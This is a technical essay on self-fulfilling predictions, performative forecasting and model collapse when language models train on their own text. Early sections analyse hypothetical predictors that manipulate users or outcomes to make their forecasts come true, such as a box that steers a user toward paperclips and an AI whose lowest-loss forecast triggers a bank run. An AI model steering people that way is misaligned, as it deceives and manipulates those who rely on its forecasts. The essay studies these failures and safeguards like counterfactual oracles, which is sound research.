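AI safety researchers argued over this distinction in 2019. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a company builds a machine that learns to predict whatever people ask it about, and its staff disagree about whether it will manipulate the world. An intern argues that several forecasts might each come true if published, so the machine would need a way to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like past observations, and that it might settle on a self-fulfilling forecast or cycle between forecasts forever. An economist compares its training to a prediction market, where a trader who can cause a surprising event profits by betting on it first. Demski did not endorse any one character's view.

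John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor need not model itself. A machine-learning system whose training set includes data about itself looks for patterns in that data as it would in any other. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued, realises that publishing this opinion would cause investors to sell, and searches for a column that will still be true after people have read it. A model that turns input into a prediction does not perform this extra search by default, because the prediction is not part of the input.

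Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A model whose picture of the world includes itself would be simpler if it stored its method of prediction only once, so Hubinger expected training to produce a model that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Maxwell answered that the training data usually contain nothing about that machinery. Their dispute is about whether a model could recognise its own influence, and it doesn't settle whether training would reward the model for using that influence.

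Lukas Finnveden's comments addressed how the model is rewarded. He agreed that a model trained on a fixed file of situations and outcomes would probably behave as Maxwell described, because its predictions cannot change those outcomes. But he argued that if the model's predictions are published and the loss depends on what happens next, a model that can find fixed points will do better than one that can't. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning. Finnveden answered that developers might set up such a system while believing they were doing ordinary supervised training.

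Finnveden proposed an extreme case, an algorithm that changes itself at random by an amount proportional to its error. In the world of $g(p)$, this algorithm would keep moving through 0.5, where its loss is high, and slow down near 0 and 1, where its loss is low. It would spend most of its time at self-fulfilling forecasts without modelling anything. As Finnveden noted, gradient descent instead treats the data as constant at each step, so Maxwell's view fits the test-time training step. But Finnveden's argument applies to any outer process that keeps or discards models based on how well they predicted a world they influenced.

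Vanessa Kosoy showed how far predictions can drift without any such selection. When Kosoy's machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often B occurs, as if its predictions had no effect, and predicts B that often. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate rises. Each time the machine fully refits its estimate to new data, the gap between the estimate and 100% shrinks by 1% of its current size, and the machine ends up always predicting B.

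A commenter called Bunthut won the $100 prize that Maxwell had offered for a clear account of what could go wrong. In Bunthut's example, a machine believes that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips, but doesn't know that it is itself the box. A user asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how hard the user works to protect them, which depends on the box's prediction. The machine works out that such a box would give the lowest probability that would prove correct, so it gives that answer. The user gives up on digital storage and buys paper. The machine's belief about the box was arbitrary, but acting on it made it true, as with the rumour about Merton's bank.

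Demski thought that drifting into self-fulfilling forecasts could be hard to distinguish from searching for them. Suppose that someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. The machine learns which predictions work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular. Together, the person and the machine carry out a search for predictable behaviour that nobody designed. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it may predict the end result straight away.

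### Why a good scoring rule does not guarantee a correct forecast

Forecasters often use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true beliefs. The usual language-model loss is such a rule with the sign reversed. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when it does.

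The problem is visible in the derivative. If $f(p)$ is the chance of an event after forecast $p$, the expected loss is

$$L(p) = -f(p)\log p - \big(1-f(p)\big)\log\big(1-p\big).$$

At a fixed point, where $f(p) = p$, the effect of fitting the current data is zero, and what remains is

$$L'(p) = f'(p)\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The forecaster can lower the loss by moving away from the correct forecast unless $f'(p)$ is zero or the forecast is exactly one half. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the forecaster gains by exaggerating, which makes the outcome more certain, as with the coin whose stable forecast was 76.7% and whose optimal forecast was 90%.

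Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are worlds with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better, even if the world dampens the forecaster's influence. They also proved that when $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.

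One of their examples is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run, given the forecast, is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The table shows the average loss under the logarithmic score at the three fixed points and at the best forecast on either side of 60%.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
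| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both correct and have the same loss, although the bank probably survives after the first and probably fails after the second. The forecast with the lowest loss is 97%, which is slightly wrong and very likely to ruin the bank. Drifting and seeking therefore lead to different forecasts. A learner that starts at 20% and refits to what it observes drifts down to 10%, while a process that selects for low loss ends up at 97%.

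*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar danger with share prices, where forecasting a fall can cause the sell-off that makes the forecast true. People might refuse to act on forecasts that lead to bad outcomes, but the model would then have an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to its readers, who may be poor judges of distant futures.

How much accuracy a forecaster gives up depends on its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues bound the gap between the best forecast and the chance it produces by $L_f L_G/\gamma$, where $L_f$ limits how strongly the forecast moves that chance, and $L_G$ and $\gamma$ describe the steepness and curvature of the scoring rule. For events with two outcomes and limited influence, they could design scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close as they liked to a fixed point. They proved this impossible for three or more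 outcomes, and a language model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors larger than 5 to 10% were common.

When a forecast does not affect the random variation in a numerical outcome, exaggerating the forecast does not make the outcome more certain, and under squared error the correct forecast is also the best one. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds that this holds when the forecaster knows exactly how a decision-maker will react. When the reaction is uncertain, the forecaster can reduce variance by accepting some bias, so the best forecast is generally biased.

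Repeated retraining and gradient descent hold the outcomes fixed during each update, so they give the predictor no incentive to exaggerate. Oesterheld and colleagues found that these methods do not favor one fixed point over another. If the newspaper's AI were trained this way, it would not seek the 97% forecast, but it could still start at 70% and drift to 90%.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

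Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" whose answers can't influence the outcomes used to score it. Occasionally, a random mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an erasure event. The oracle receives a reward only after an erasure, when an automatic system compares the hidden answer with what happened.

If the answer is erased with probability $e$, and the event has chance $q$ when nobody reads the answer, the expected reward for a forecast $p$ is $e\,S(p,q)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule. Because $q$ does not depend on $p$, the best answer is $p = q$, and the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers.

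The drawback is that the answers people read may be wrong about the world they live in. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening if the forecast stays hidden, and a chance of $g(p)$ if people read a forecast of $p$. The oracle answers 30%, and once people read this, the chance falls to 22%. For warnings, this is often what users want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that a forecast of future risks should ideally be self-negating, because people who read it can act to prevent the harm.

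The design also requires someone to find out what happens after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's answer. Users must also not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then account for how people react to the second's, and an oracle's answer would again affect the outcome being predicted. A test-time training system that trained only on independent data would face both requirements, since it would have to collect such data and keep other copies' answers out of it.

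### Accurate predictions that do harm

Doctors use prediction models to choose treatments, and the treatment affects the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients while showing good discrimination after deployment. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, for example how often it gives a patient who survives a better score than one who dies.

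Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients, and 50% of the first group and 70% of the second survive. A model learns these figures. Because the treatment is unpleasant, the hospital stops giving it to anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%. Without treatment, survival in the first group falls to 20%. The model now ranks a survivor above a non-survivor 75% of the time, counting ties as half, up from 60%. Its discrimination has improved because 30 of every 100 patients in the first group died who would have lived with treatment.

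Another check would at first reveal the problem. The model predicts that 50% of the first group will survive, but only 20% do, so it is no longer well calibrated. If the hospital then retrains the model on the new records, the model will correctly predict 20%. Its average loss will have fallen from 0.65 nats under the old policy to 0.56, and the lower prediction will seem to justify withholding the treatment.

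The paper also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because deploying it did not change the data. The retrained model in this example is well calibrated both times. The hospital had already stopped treating the first group, so deploying the new version changes nothing, and the baseline already includes the harm.

King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", so neither people nor machines have a reason to correct them. A prediction can even confirm itself by changing only the records. If police send more patrols to an area a model has marked as a crime hotspot, officers record more crime there, whether or not more occurs. Similarly, the coding agent's guess about the date parser can direct its search and so fill its log with entries about the parser. A low loss on that log therefore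 does not show that the parser was at fault. To find out, someone would have to look where the guess had not directed the search, as Merton did with the unions that had changed their rules.

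## What a model can learn from its own samples

An agent's session log mixes outside text with text the agent wrote. The outside text can contain new information about the billing program. The agent's text came from its own weights, so it is less clear what training on it could add. If the model samples from exactly the probabilities that the training step adjusts, training on this text adds nothing on average. Few systems meet this condition, and even in those that do, the weights still drift randomly.

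### Why the average update is zero

Let $p_W(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $W$ gives to a text $x$. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Since $\nabla p_W = p_W \nabla \log p_W$,

$$0 = \sum_x \nabla p_W(x) = \sum_x p_W(x)\,\nabla \log p_W(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_W}\big[\nabla \log p_W(x)\big].$$

Test-time training updates the weights along $\nabla \log p_W(x)$, where $x$ is the text being trained on. If $x$ is sampled from $p_W$, the expected update is zero. This is the single-step counterpart of Hardt's result that retraining a model only on its own text leaves it unchanged.

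The same argument applies to each token separately. Whether the preceding text is a user's request, a tool's output, or anything else, the gradient from the model's own next token averages to zero. This requires that the weights being updated are the same ones that generated the token, which is true in TTT-E2E because the weights stay fixed while the model writes each chunk.

Text from any other source $q$ does give an average push, and it is towards that source. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, use this fact to study reinforcement learning:

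$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\nabla \log p_W(x)\big] = -\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_W).$$

The KL divergence on the right is the extra loss from predicting $q$'s text with $p_W$ instead of with $q$. Gradient descent on this term makes $p_W$ more like $q$.

### How sampling noise accumulates

No single update equals the average. Suppose a model writes A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, and each update moves $p$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards what the model just wrote:

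$$p' = p + \eta\,(x - p),$$

where $x$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. The mean of $x$ is $p$, so the mean of $p'$ is also $p$. But the update adds a variance of $\eta^2 p(1-p)$, and this reduces the model's variety:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p'(1-p')\big] = p - p^2 - \eta^2 p(1-p) = (1-\eta^2)\,p(1-p).$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is half the chance that two samples differ. With $\eta = 0.1$, it shrinks by 1% per update on average. The model generates 105 chunks in each of Luo and colleagues' long streams, and after 105 updates about 35% of the quantity remains. If the model starts at $p = 0.5$, the chance that two samples differ falls from 50% to about 17% on average.

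By the end of each run, the model writes almost only A or almost only B. The average probability of A across runs stays constant, so a model that starts with a 0.9 probability of writing A ends up writing almost only A in 90% of runs and almost only B in the rest. An average over many runs would show no change, even though the outputs in every run had lost their variety.

*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves this for a much wider class of distributions. If a model refits exactly to a finite sample of its own output each round, its expected output never changes, but it converges to a single outcome chosen by chance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares the process to genetic drift, in which one variant of a gene takes over a finite population without being fitter.

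If each update averages over $n$ independent samples, the expected loss of variety per update falls to $\eta^2/n$. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) simulates full retraining ($\eta = 1$) on 100 samples. By this formula, that loses 1% per round, the same as the single-sample learner with $\eta = 0.1$. With 1,000 samples, losing half the variety would take about 700 rounds. But a chunk of a thousand tokens does not contain a thousand samples of one choice, because nearly every token follows a different context. A coding agent, for example, may decide which file to suspect only once in a session.

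Borkar also showed that any constant share of fresh outside data prevents the collapse. The model's output then matches the outside source on average but fluctuates around it. In the two-outcome case with $\eta = 0.1$, if one outcome in ten comes from outside, the average of $p(1-p)$ settles at 64% of the source's value. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 raises this to 95%.

For the noise to cancel on average, the random numbers used for sampling must also be new each time. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced a much faster collapse to vLLM, a program for running language models. For each possible token, vLLM draws a random number with mean 1, then picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If all requests in a batch carry the same seed, they all get the same numbers, and if the script reuses that seed, the next round of training gets them too. A token that happens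 to draw a small number is then picked in many texts at once, fine-tuning makes it more probable, and the same small number favours it again in the next round.

In Liu and Han's simplified model, for example, a token might start with a probability of 10% and get a lucky random draw of 0.1. If every round reuses that draw and fits its data fully, the token's probability rises to 41%, then 86%, then 98%. With a new draw each round, its average probability would stay at 10%. In one of their experiments, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 after three rounds with a repeated seed, but only to 0.95 when the seed changed.

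### When the sampler leaves out rare tokens

Most systems alter the model's probabilities before sampling, because very unlikely tokens tend to make the text worse. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Luo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.95 in their main experiments.

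With this setting, a model that gives a 96% probability to A and 4% to B always writes A. Under the two-outcome rule with $\eta = 0.1$, every update then cuts B's probability by a tenth, and after 22 updates it is below 0.4%. Under faithful sampling, B's average probability would still be 4%.

A low temperature biases the samples towards likely tokens without excluding any token. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so at $T = 0.7$, with two possible tokens, the sampler draws a token with probability 60% about 64% of the time. Training on these samples moves the model's probability towards 64%, and the sampler then draws the token even more often.

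Wang, Steeves and Liu call a sampler sharper than the model if it favours tokens more strongly the more probable they already are, as top-p sampling and temperatures below one do. They proved that when every token has the same positive training weight, as in ordinary next-token training, a sharper sampler lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, while a temperature above one raises it. The proof holds for small steps and treats each context as having its own adjustable probabilities, whereas contexts in a real network share weights. They also analysed a simplified model in which the pull towards lower entropy weakens as the tokens the sampler excludes become rarer, so the decline slows over time.

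One remedy is to compute the training loss from the same truncated probabilities that the sampler used, which makes the average update zero again. Reweighting the sampled tokens does not remove the drift, because no weight on them can make up for the tokens that truncation excluded. The usual correction only multiplies the drift by the share of probability that the sampler kept.

Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, proved a related result about the chance that two draws of the next token match. If a sampler keeps 20 of 100 equally likely tokens, that chance rises from 1% to 5%. The result does not show what happens to whole texts. When Srivastava trained GPT-2 repeatedly on its own untruncated samples, rare words disappeared but the model used common words more evenly, which the two-outcome case does not predict. Removing truncation only halved the damage that Luo and colleagues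 measured, so truncation does not fully explain it.

### Step sizes and optimisers

The gradient averages to zero at one setting of the weights, but after a step of finite size, the average change in the model's probabilities may not be exactly zero.

Suppose a model outputs A with probability $p = 0.9$ and B otherwise, and stores this preference as log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Training on its own output with a gradient step of size 1 raises the log-odds by 0.1 after an A and lowers them by 0.9 after a B, so on average they don't change. The average probability of A still falls from 0.900 to 0.896, because probability is a curved function of the log-odds. A step ten times smaller makes this shift about a hundred times smaller. A second step on the same text adds a further error, because the first step has already fitted the weights to that text and they are no longer the weights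 that generated it.

Adaptive optimisers can cause a much larger bias. Adam, the most common one, divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. On the first step, that measure equals the size of the current gradient, so only the gradient's sign affects the update. In the example above, Adam's first step raises the log-odds by one learning rate 90% of the time and lowers them by the same amount 10% of the time. This moves the log-odds towards A by 0.8 learning rates on average, whereas ordinary gradient descent would not move them on average. A system that resets its optimiser for every task repeats this first step on each task.

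The problem is smaller in later steps, which use a longer history, but it does not disappear. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs a repeating cycle of three gradients on which Adam drifts in one direction, even though their running averages sum to zero. *Formal guarantees for heuristic optimization algorithms used in machine learning* (2022) shows more generally that letting the current gradient affect its own step size creates "a spurious bias in the update direction".

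Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a step, can have a similar effect. In the log-odds example, a cap of 0.5 doesn't change the frequent moves of 0.1 but shortens the rare move of 0.9, so the average move favours A. Luo and colleagues clip the gradient for each chunk, so clipping could also cause drift in their experiments.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

The samples so far have been choices with no right answer, but many of an agent's choices depend on facts it cannot see. People who write that a bug is in the date parser have usually seen some sign of it, so in human text the sentence is evidence about the bug. Training on human text teaches the agent to read the sentence that way even when the agent wrote it as a guess, which is not evidence.

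In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error a delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is, but the recordings do not include that knowledge. Their expert always opens the right box, but the argument also works for one who does so 90% of the time.

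Suppose that the prize is equally likely to be in either box. The model now has to choose, and it picks box A at random. If it treats this pick as it would treat the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \text{A}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(\text{A})$, meaning that the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was. The pick is then equally likely in both cases, so it cancels:

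$$P(\text{prize in A} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{A})) = 0.5.$$

A random pick of B would have lowered the belief in A to 0.1. The average over the two picks is still 0.5, so this error, like sampling noise, doesn't show up in the average. But in each run, the model assigns 90% probability to one option without any evidence for it.

The false confidence can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the model shakes box A before opening it, and a box rattles 75% of the time if it holds the prize and 25% of the time if it does not. Box A does not rattle. The probability that it holds the prize should now be 25%, but a model that counted its own pick as evidence still puts it at 75%.

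Ortega and colleagues simulated a longer version with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that the chosen machine is the best, relative to any other, by six. A loss only divides those odds by three, so they double each time the model plays a machine and loses. In one run, the model played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the simulation treated past choices as interventions, all three runs came to favour the best machine.

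The same error can appear within a single answer from a language model. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that does not know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the guess is in its context, the model continues as if the guess came from someone who knew the answer.

The size of the error depends on what other information the model has. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden fact. For example, if an error message includes the number of the faulty line, the agent's earlier guess about the location hardly matters.

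### Leaving the model's own tokens out of the loss

Test-time training on the whole log can make a delusion last, because the gradient step reinforces the agent's guess just as if an expert had written it. The obvious fix is to keep the agent's tokens in the context but compute the loss only on the others:

$$\ell_{\text{obs}}(W) = -\sum_{t \in \text{obs}} \log p_W(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where "obs" stands for the positions of tokens that the agent did not write.

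This matches the correct use of evidence. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. Treating the action as an intervention gives

$$P(h \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(h)\,P(o \mid h, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid h)$, which would treat the action as an expert's, has dropped out, leaving $P(o \mid h, a)$, the effect of the action.

Leaving out the agent's tokens keeps the guess from becoming a training target, but the guess can still mislead the agent while it is in the context. Training on observations can correct this. In the two-box case, a deluded model assigns a 90% probability to finding a prize but finds one 50% of the time. Its average loss is 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 50%, so on average the updates move it towards the correct prediction. Douglas and colleagues proved, for a simple class of decision problems, that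 repeated retraining on a model's actions and the environment's responses eliminates such delusions in the limit.

The rule has a drawback, because an agent's actions can be informative once an outside result has selected among them. In a card game that Douglas and colleagues use, three diamonds in a row always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time, and everything else loses. When players choose at random, only a third of the winning games begin with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners opens with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always completes the winning sequence. Retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of diamond openings to a half, and a second round raises it to two thirds, because knowing which games won provides new information.

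Luo and colleagues make a similar point about source masking, their term for leaving generated text out of training. Masking worked well when the labels for who wrote what were correct, but got worse as they corrupted the labels. Even with correct labels, all of an agent's actions carry the same one, so masking cannot separate useful actions from harmful ones.

### When an observation is informative

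An observation helps to decide between two explanations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, if it is more likely under one than the other. It multiplies the odds between them by

$$\frac{P(o \mid h_1, a)}{P(o \mid h_2, a)}.$$

Suppose a coding agent changes the date parser and reruns a failing test. If the test would pass only if the parser was at fault, the result is strong evidence whether the test passes or fails. If a missing configuration file makes the test fail regardless, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing about the parser. The agent also learns nothing about the fault by reopening a file it has just edited, since the file contains its edit wherever the fault lies.

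Repetition also yields less new information. An error message may rule out several explanations the first time it appears, but if nothing has changed, seeing it a tenth time rules out no more.

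## Experiments with models that train on their own text

Sampling noise, truncated sampling and gradient clipping can each make a model drift when it trains on its own text, but the theory doesn't predict how much harm this does. In 2026, Luo and colleagues measured the harm by having language models write for a long time while training on what they wrote. The models became much worse at predicting human-written text. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the training text instead, almost all of the damage disappeared.

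In other experiments, outside sources supply the questions and the model supplies only the labels it trains on. These models can become almost perfectly self-consistent while getting nearly every answer wrong.

### Long streams of self-generated text

Luo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a TTT-E2E model with 125 million parameters. Its attention covers the last 8,192 tokens. After every chunk of 1,024 tokens, it takes one gradient step, which changes only the MLPs in its last three layers. They trained this model and a 760-million-parameter one themselves, first on web text and then on books. They also used the 3-billion-parameter model that Tandon and colleagues had released.

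Each stream lasts 128 chunks, or 128K tokens. The model first reads and trains on eight chunks of a real book, then writes 105 chunks of its own. At 15 points in the stream, the experimenters pause it and measure the model's loss on a later passage of the same book. They then restore the weights and the attention exactly, so the test passage has no effect on what follows.

A control model starts from the same weights and the same eight chunks but discards every update on generated text. It still reads its own recent text through attention. The final gap between the two models is therefore the total effect of keeping the updates, including the effect of any changes they caused in the text the model wrote.

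Over six books with five random seeds each, retaining the updates added 3.01 nats to the final loss at 125 million parameters, 6.00 nats at 760 million and 0.40 nats at 3 billion. The geometric mean probability that the model gave human-written tokens was therefore about a twentieth of the control's at 125 million parameters and about two thirds of it at 3 billion.

The two models stayed close together for about the first 8,000 generated tokens, and the damage appeared only after that. Tandon and colleagues had checked continuations of that length and found them reasonable. Their finding agrees with this result, because their check was too short to reveal the problem.

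The same kind of update does help on real text. On identical book passages, keeping the updates lowered the 125-million-parameter model's loss by 0.034 nats on one set of books and 0.085 on another, compared with running it without them. These gains are tiny beside a loss of three nats, so updating could do far more harm than good in a system that sometimes trains on its own text.

Models that were not built for test-time training are also at risk. Luo and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, an ordinary open-weight language model, and used Adam to update one matrix in each of its last four layers after every chunk. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, this added 1.231 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 2.35. At $10^{-5}$, the estimate was 0.026 nats, and the interval included zero. The lower rate kept most of the benefit on real text, where it reduced the loss by 0.139 nats, compared with 0.168 at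 the higher rate. But slower updates may only need a longer stream to cause harm, and these streams stopped at 128 chunks.

### Letting a frozen copy do the writing

Luo and colleagues next broke the feedback loop by having a frozen copy of the starting model write the text that a separate learner trained on. The learner still updated after each of the 105 chunks, and every chunk was still machine-written, but the updates could no longer change the text. The added loss fell from 3.01 to 0.052 nats at 125 million parameters and from 6.00 to 0.073 nats at 760 million, a reduction of over 98% in both cases.

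Generated text is therefore not harmful enough by itself to explain the result, at least when it comes from the model's own starting weights. When a frozen copy of the model generates the text, every update trains the model towards the same target, and an error in one update does not carry over into the next chunk. If the model being trained generates the text instead, each update also changes the target.

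A separate run on eight books rules out another explanation, that the model fails because its weights have moved too far. The table gives the results for the 125-million-parameter model. Distance is the size of the change in the fast weights relative to their starting size.

| Text trained on after the real opening | Final loss in nats | Distance moved | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
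| None (updates discarded) | 3.68 | 0.50% | 2% |
| The model's own | 6.51 | 0.86% | 99% |
| A frozen copy's | 3.75 | 1.39% | 1% |
| The real book | 3.32 | 1.76% | not applicable |

The model that trained on the real book moved furthest from its starting weights and predicted best, while the model in the closed loop moved about half as far and predicted worst. A developer who monitored only this distance would have misjudged which model was doing worse.

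### Reading the text and training on it

The text from the closed loop is almost entirely repetition. Such text could do harm even if the model only attended to it and never trained on it. Results from the frozen writer can't show whether it does, because the frozen writer never produces such text.

Luo and colleagues therefore recorded a degraded stream and replayed it to copies of the model that had adapted to other books. Each copy read the recording twice from the same starting point, once without updating and once while updating on it. At 125 million parameters, reading alone added 1.606 nats to the loss on real text, and updating on the same tokens added another 2.268.

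At 3 billion parameters, updating on recorded text added 0.193 nats beyond the effect of reading it. The average was positive for each of the six books behind the recordings, ranging from 0.06 to 0.42 nats. This supports the result for the largest model, where the live experiment showed a much smaller effect than at the other sizes. But the replay figures can't be used to work out what share of the live damage came from updating, because the live model was reading different text.

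A model that repeats itself does not always get worse at predicting human text. Qwen3-4B repeated itself heavily even with updates switched off (83% of its four-token sequences were repeats), yet its loss on human text fell slightly over the stream.

### One update at a time

The endpoints combine the effects of a hundred updates. To measure the effect of a single update, Luo and colleagues copied the 125-million-parameter model just before a training step, applied the update to only one copy, and tested both on the next real passage.

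On average, keeping the update improved prediction of the generated chunk and worsened prediction of the real passage. Both effects appeared whatever the model had trained on before, but their sizes differed greatly. If the model had discarded all its earlier updates on generated text, the new update lowered the loss on its own chunk by 0.137 nats and raised the loss on real text by only 0.0045 nats. If it had kept them, the improvement shrank to 0.035 nats and the increase on real text grew to 0.038 nats.

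The damage from each update also grew along the closed-loop stream, from 0.006 nats at the first generated chunk to 0.113 at the 97th. It did not grow when the model had discarded its earlier updates or had learned from a frozen writer. If each of 105 updates did 0.0045 nats of damage and these amounts added up, the total would be less than half a nat. The actual damage was larger because earlier updates make later ones more harmful.

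The gradients may help explain why. Luo and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the gradient from a generated chunk with the gradient from the next real passage. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With earlier updates discarded, the average was −0.005, so learning the generated chunk was almost unrelated to predicting real text. In the closed loop, the average was −0.093, so the two gradients conflicted slightly. The updates with the strongest conflict did the most harm.

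Two real passages, by contrast, had an average similarity of 0.125 in the control and 0.481 in the closed loop. Presumably a badly damaged model needs much the same repair for any real passage.

### Sampling settings and step size

The main setting, top-p sampling at 0.95, biases the updates towards common tokens. Sampling from the full distribution cut the damage at 128K tokens to 1.45 nats, but the loss was rising faster at the end than under any other setting tested, so full sampling seems to have delayed the failure more than prevented it.

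The remaining damage could come from sampling noise, clipping or the finite size of the steps, and none of these experiments separates the three.

Other settings fit the theory less well. Raising the top-p threshold to 0.99 excludes fewer tokens, yet the added loss was 3.35 nats, slightly more than at 0.95. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 should have sharpened the text faster, but the added loss was 2.22 nats, less than at a temperature of 1. Each figure is based on only six books, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest that a bias towards common tokens is only part of the explanation.

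Penalizing tokens the model had already used in the current chunk worked best of the sampling changes. It cut the damage to 0.88 nats and left the loss almost flat at the end of the stream. But in a separate run, a modified training rule that gave repeated tokens less weight still left about 54% of the damage, so repetition is a symptom, and reducing it does not fix the underlying problem.

Smaller updates also helped only partly. In another set of runs, full-sized updates added 1.19 nats, while updates one sixteenth as large added 0.39 but kept less than half of the benefit on real text. Discarding updates sooner, regularly training on real text and testing updates before making them permanent can work considerably better.

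### A few sequences do most of the late harm

An average of several nats could mean that every late chunk harms the model, or that a few harm it severely. To find out which, Luo and colleagues took an eight-chunk passage from each of seven points in 24 generated sequences and replayed every passage to three different copies of the model. For each of these 504 cases, they compared the effect of reading the passage and updating on it with the effect of only reading it.

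At the start of the streams, updating on a passage raised the loss by about 0.04 nats, and no increase exceeded 0.5. By the last point, the mean increase had grown to 0.75 nats, while the median had fallen to 0.006. Only 12 of the 72 cases at that point exceeded 0.5 nats, and all 12 came from the same four sequences, which harmed all three copies. Once a sequence had become harmful to a copy, every later passage tested from it also harmed that copy.

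The other 20 sequences did little damage late on. One possible reason is that very repetitive text is easy to predict, so its gradients are small and training on it barely changes the model. Neither a passage's position in the stream nor the amount of repetition in it was enough to tell which passages were damaging.

### How far the text-stream results reach

The direction of the effect is well supported. The effect appears in all three TTT-E2E models and in Qwen3-4B at the higher learning rate, and the frozen writer changes exactly the link that matters in the theory of feedback. The size of the effect is much less certain. The 760-million-parameter model lost 6.00 nats on the main six books but only 1.26 on four longer ones, in a run with its own control. The 125-million-parameter model lost between 1.2 and 3.2 nats, depending on the set of runs.

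The damage shows no simple trend with model size. It doubled between 125 million and 760 million parameters, then fell to 0.40 nats at 3 billion. The largest model also had a different training history, so its better result could come from its size, its data or the quality of its training. All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and three points are too few to extrapolate to a model hundreds of times larger.

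All the language-modelling tests use PG-19, a collection of old books. Luo and colleagues dropped two books from the main comparison because the larger models predicted them suspiciously well, which suggests that those models had been trained on them. Most test passages come from the same book as the opening of the stream, so although the "independent" passages don't depend on the model's output, they share an author and a story with the opening.

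Some of the added loss could then come from the model forgetting that book. Forgetting is unlikely to explain most of it, because test-time training on these books lowered the loss by less than a tenth of a nat in the paired tests, and the replay experiments showed harm in copies that had adapted to other books.

The streams also differ from ordinary use in that the model writes a hundred thousand tokens with no input from a user, a tool or another document to correct it. A coding agent's log contains test results and other people's code, so for such an agent the streams are closer to a worst case than to typical use.

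### When the model supplies only the labels

A model that gets all its inputs from elsewhere still trains on its own output if its predictions serve as the labels. Researchers first met the problems this causes when adapting image classifiers. Tent (2021) adapts a classifier to blurred or noisy pictures without labelled data, by making its predictions more confident. According to *RDumb++* (2026), Tent works well on short streams, but on long, changing ones the classifier becomes overconfident and drifts towards useless predictions. Later methods skipped uncertain and redundant pictures, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it. *RDumb* (2023) instead reset the model to its starting weights at fixed intervals.

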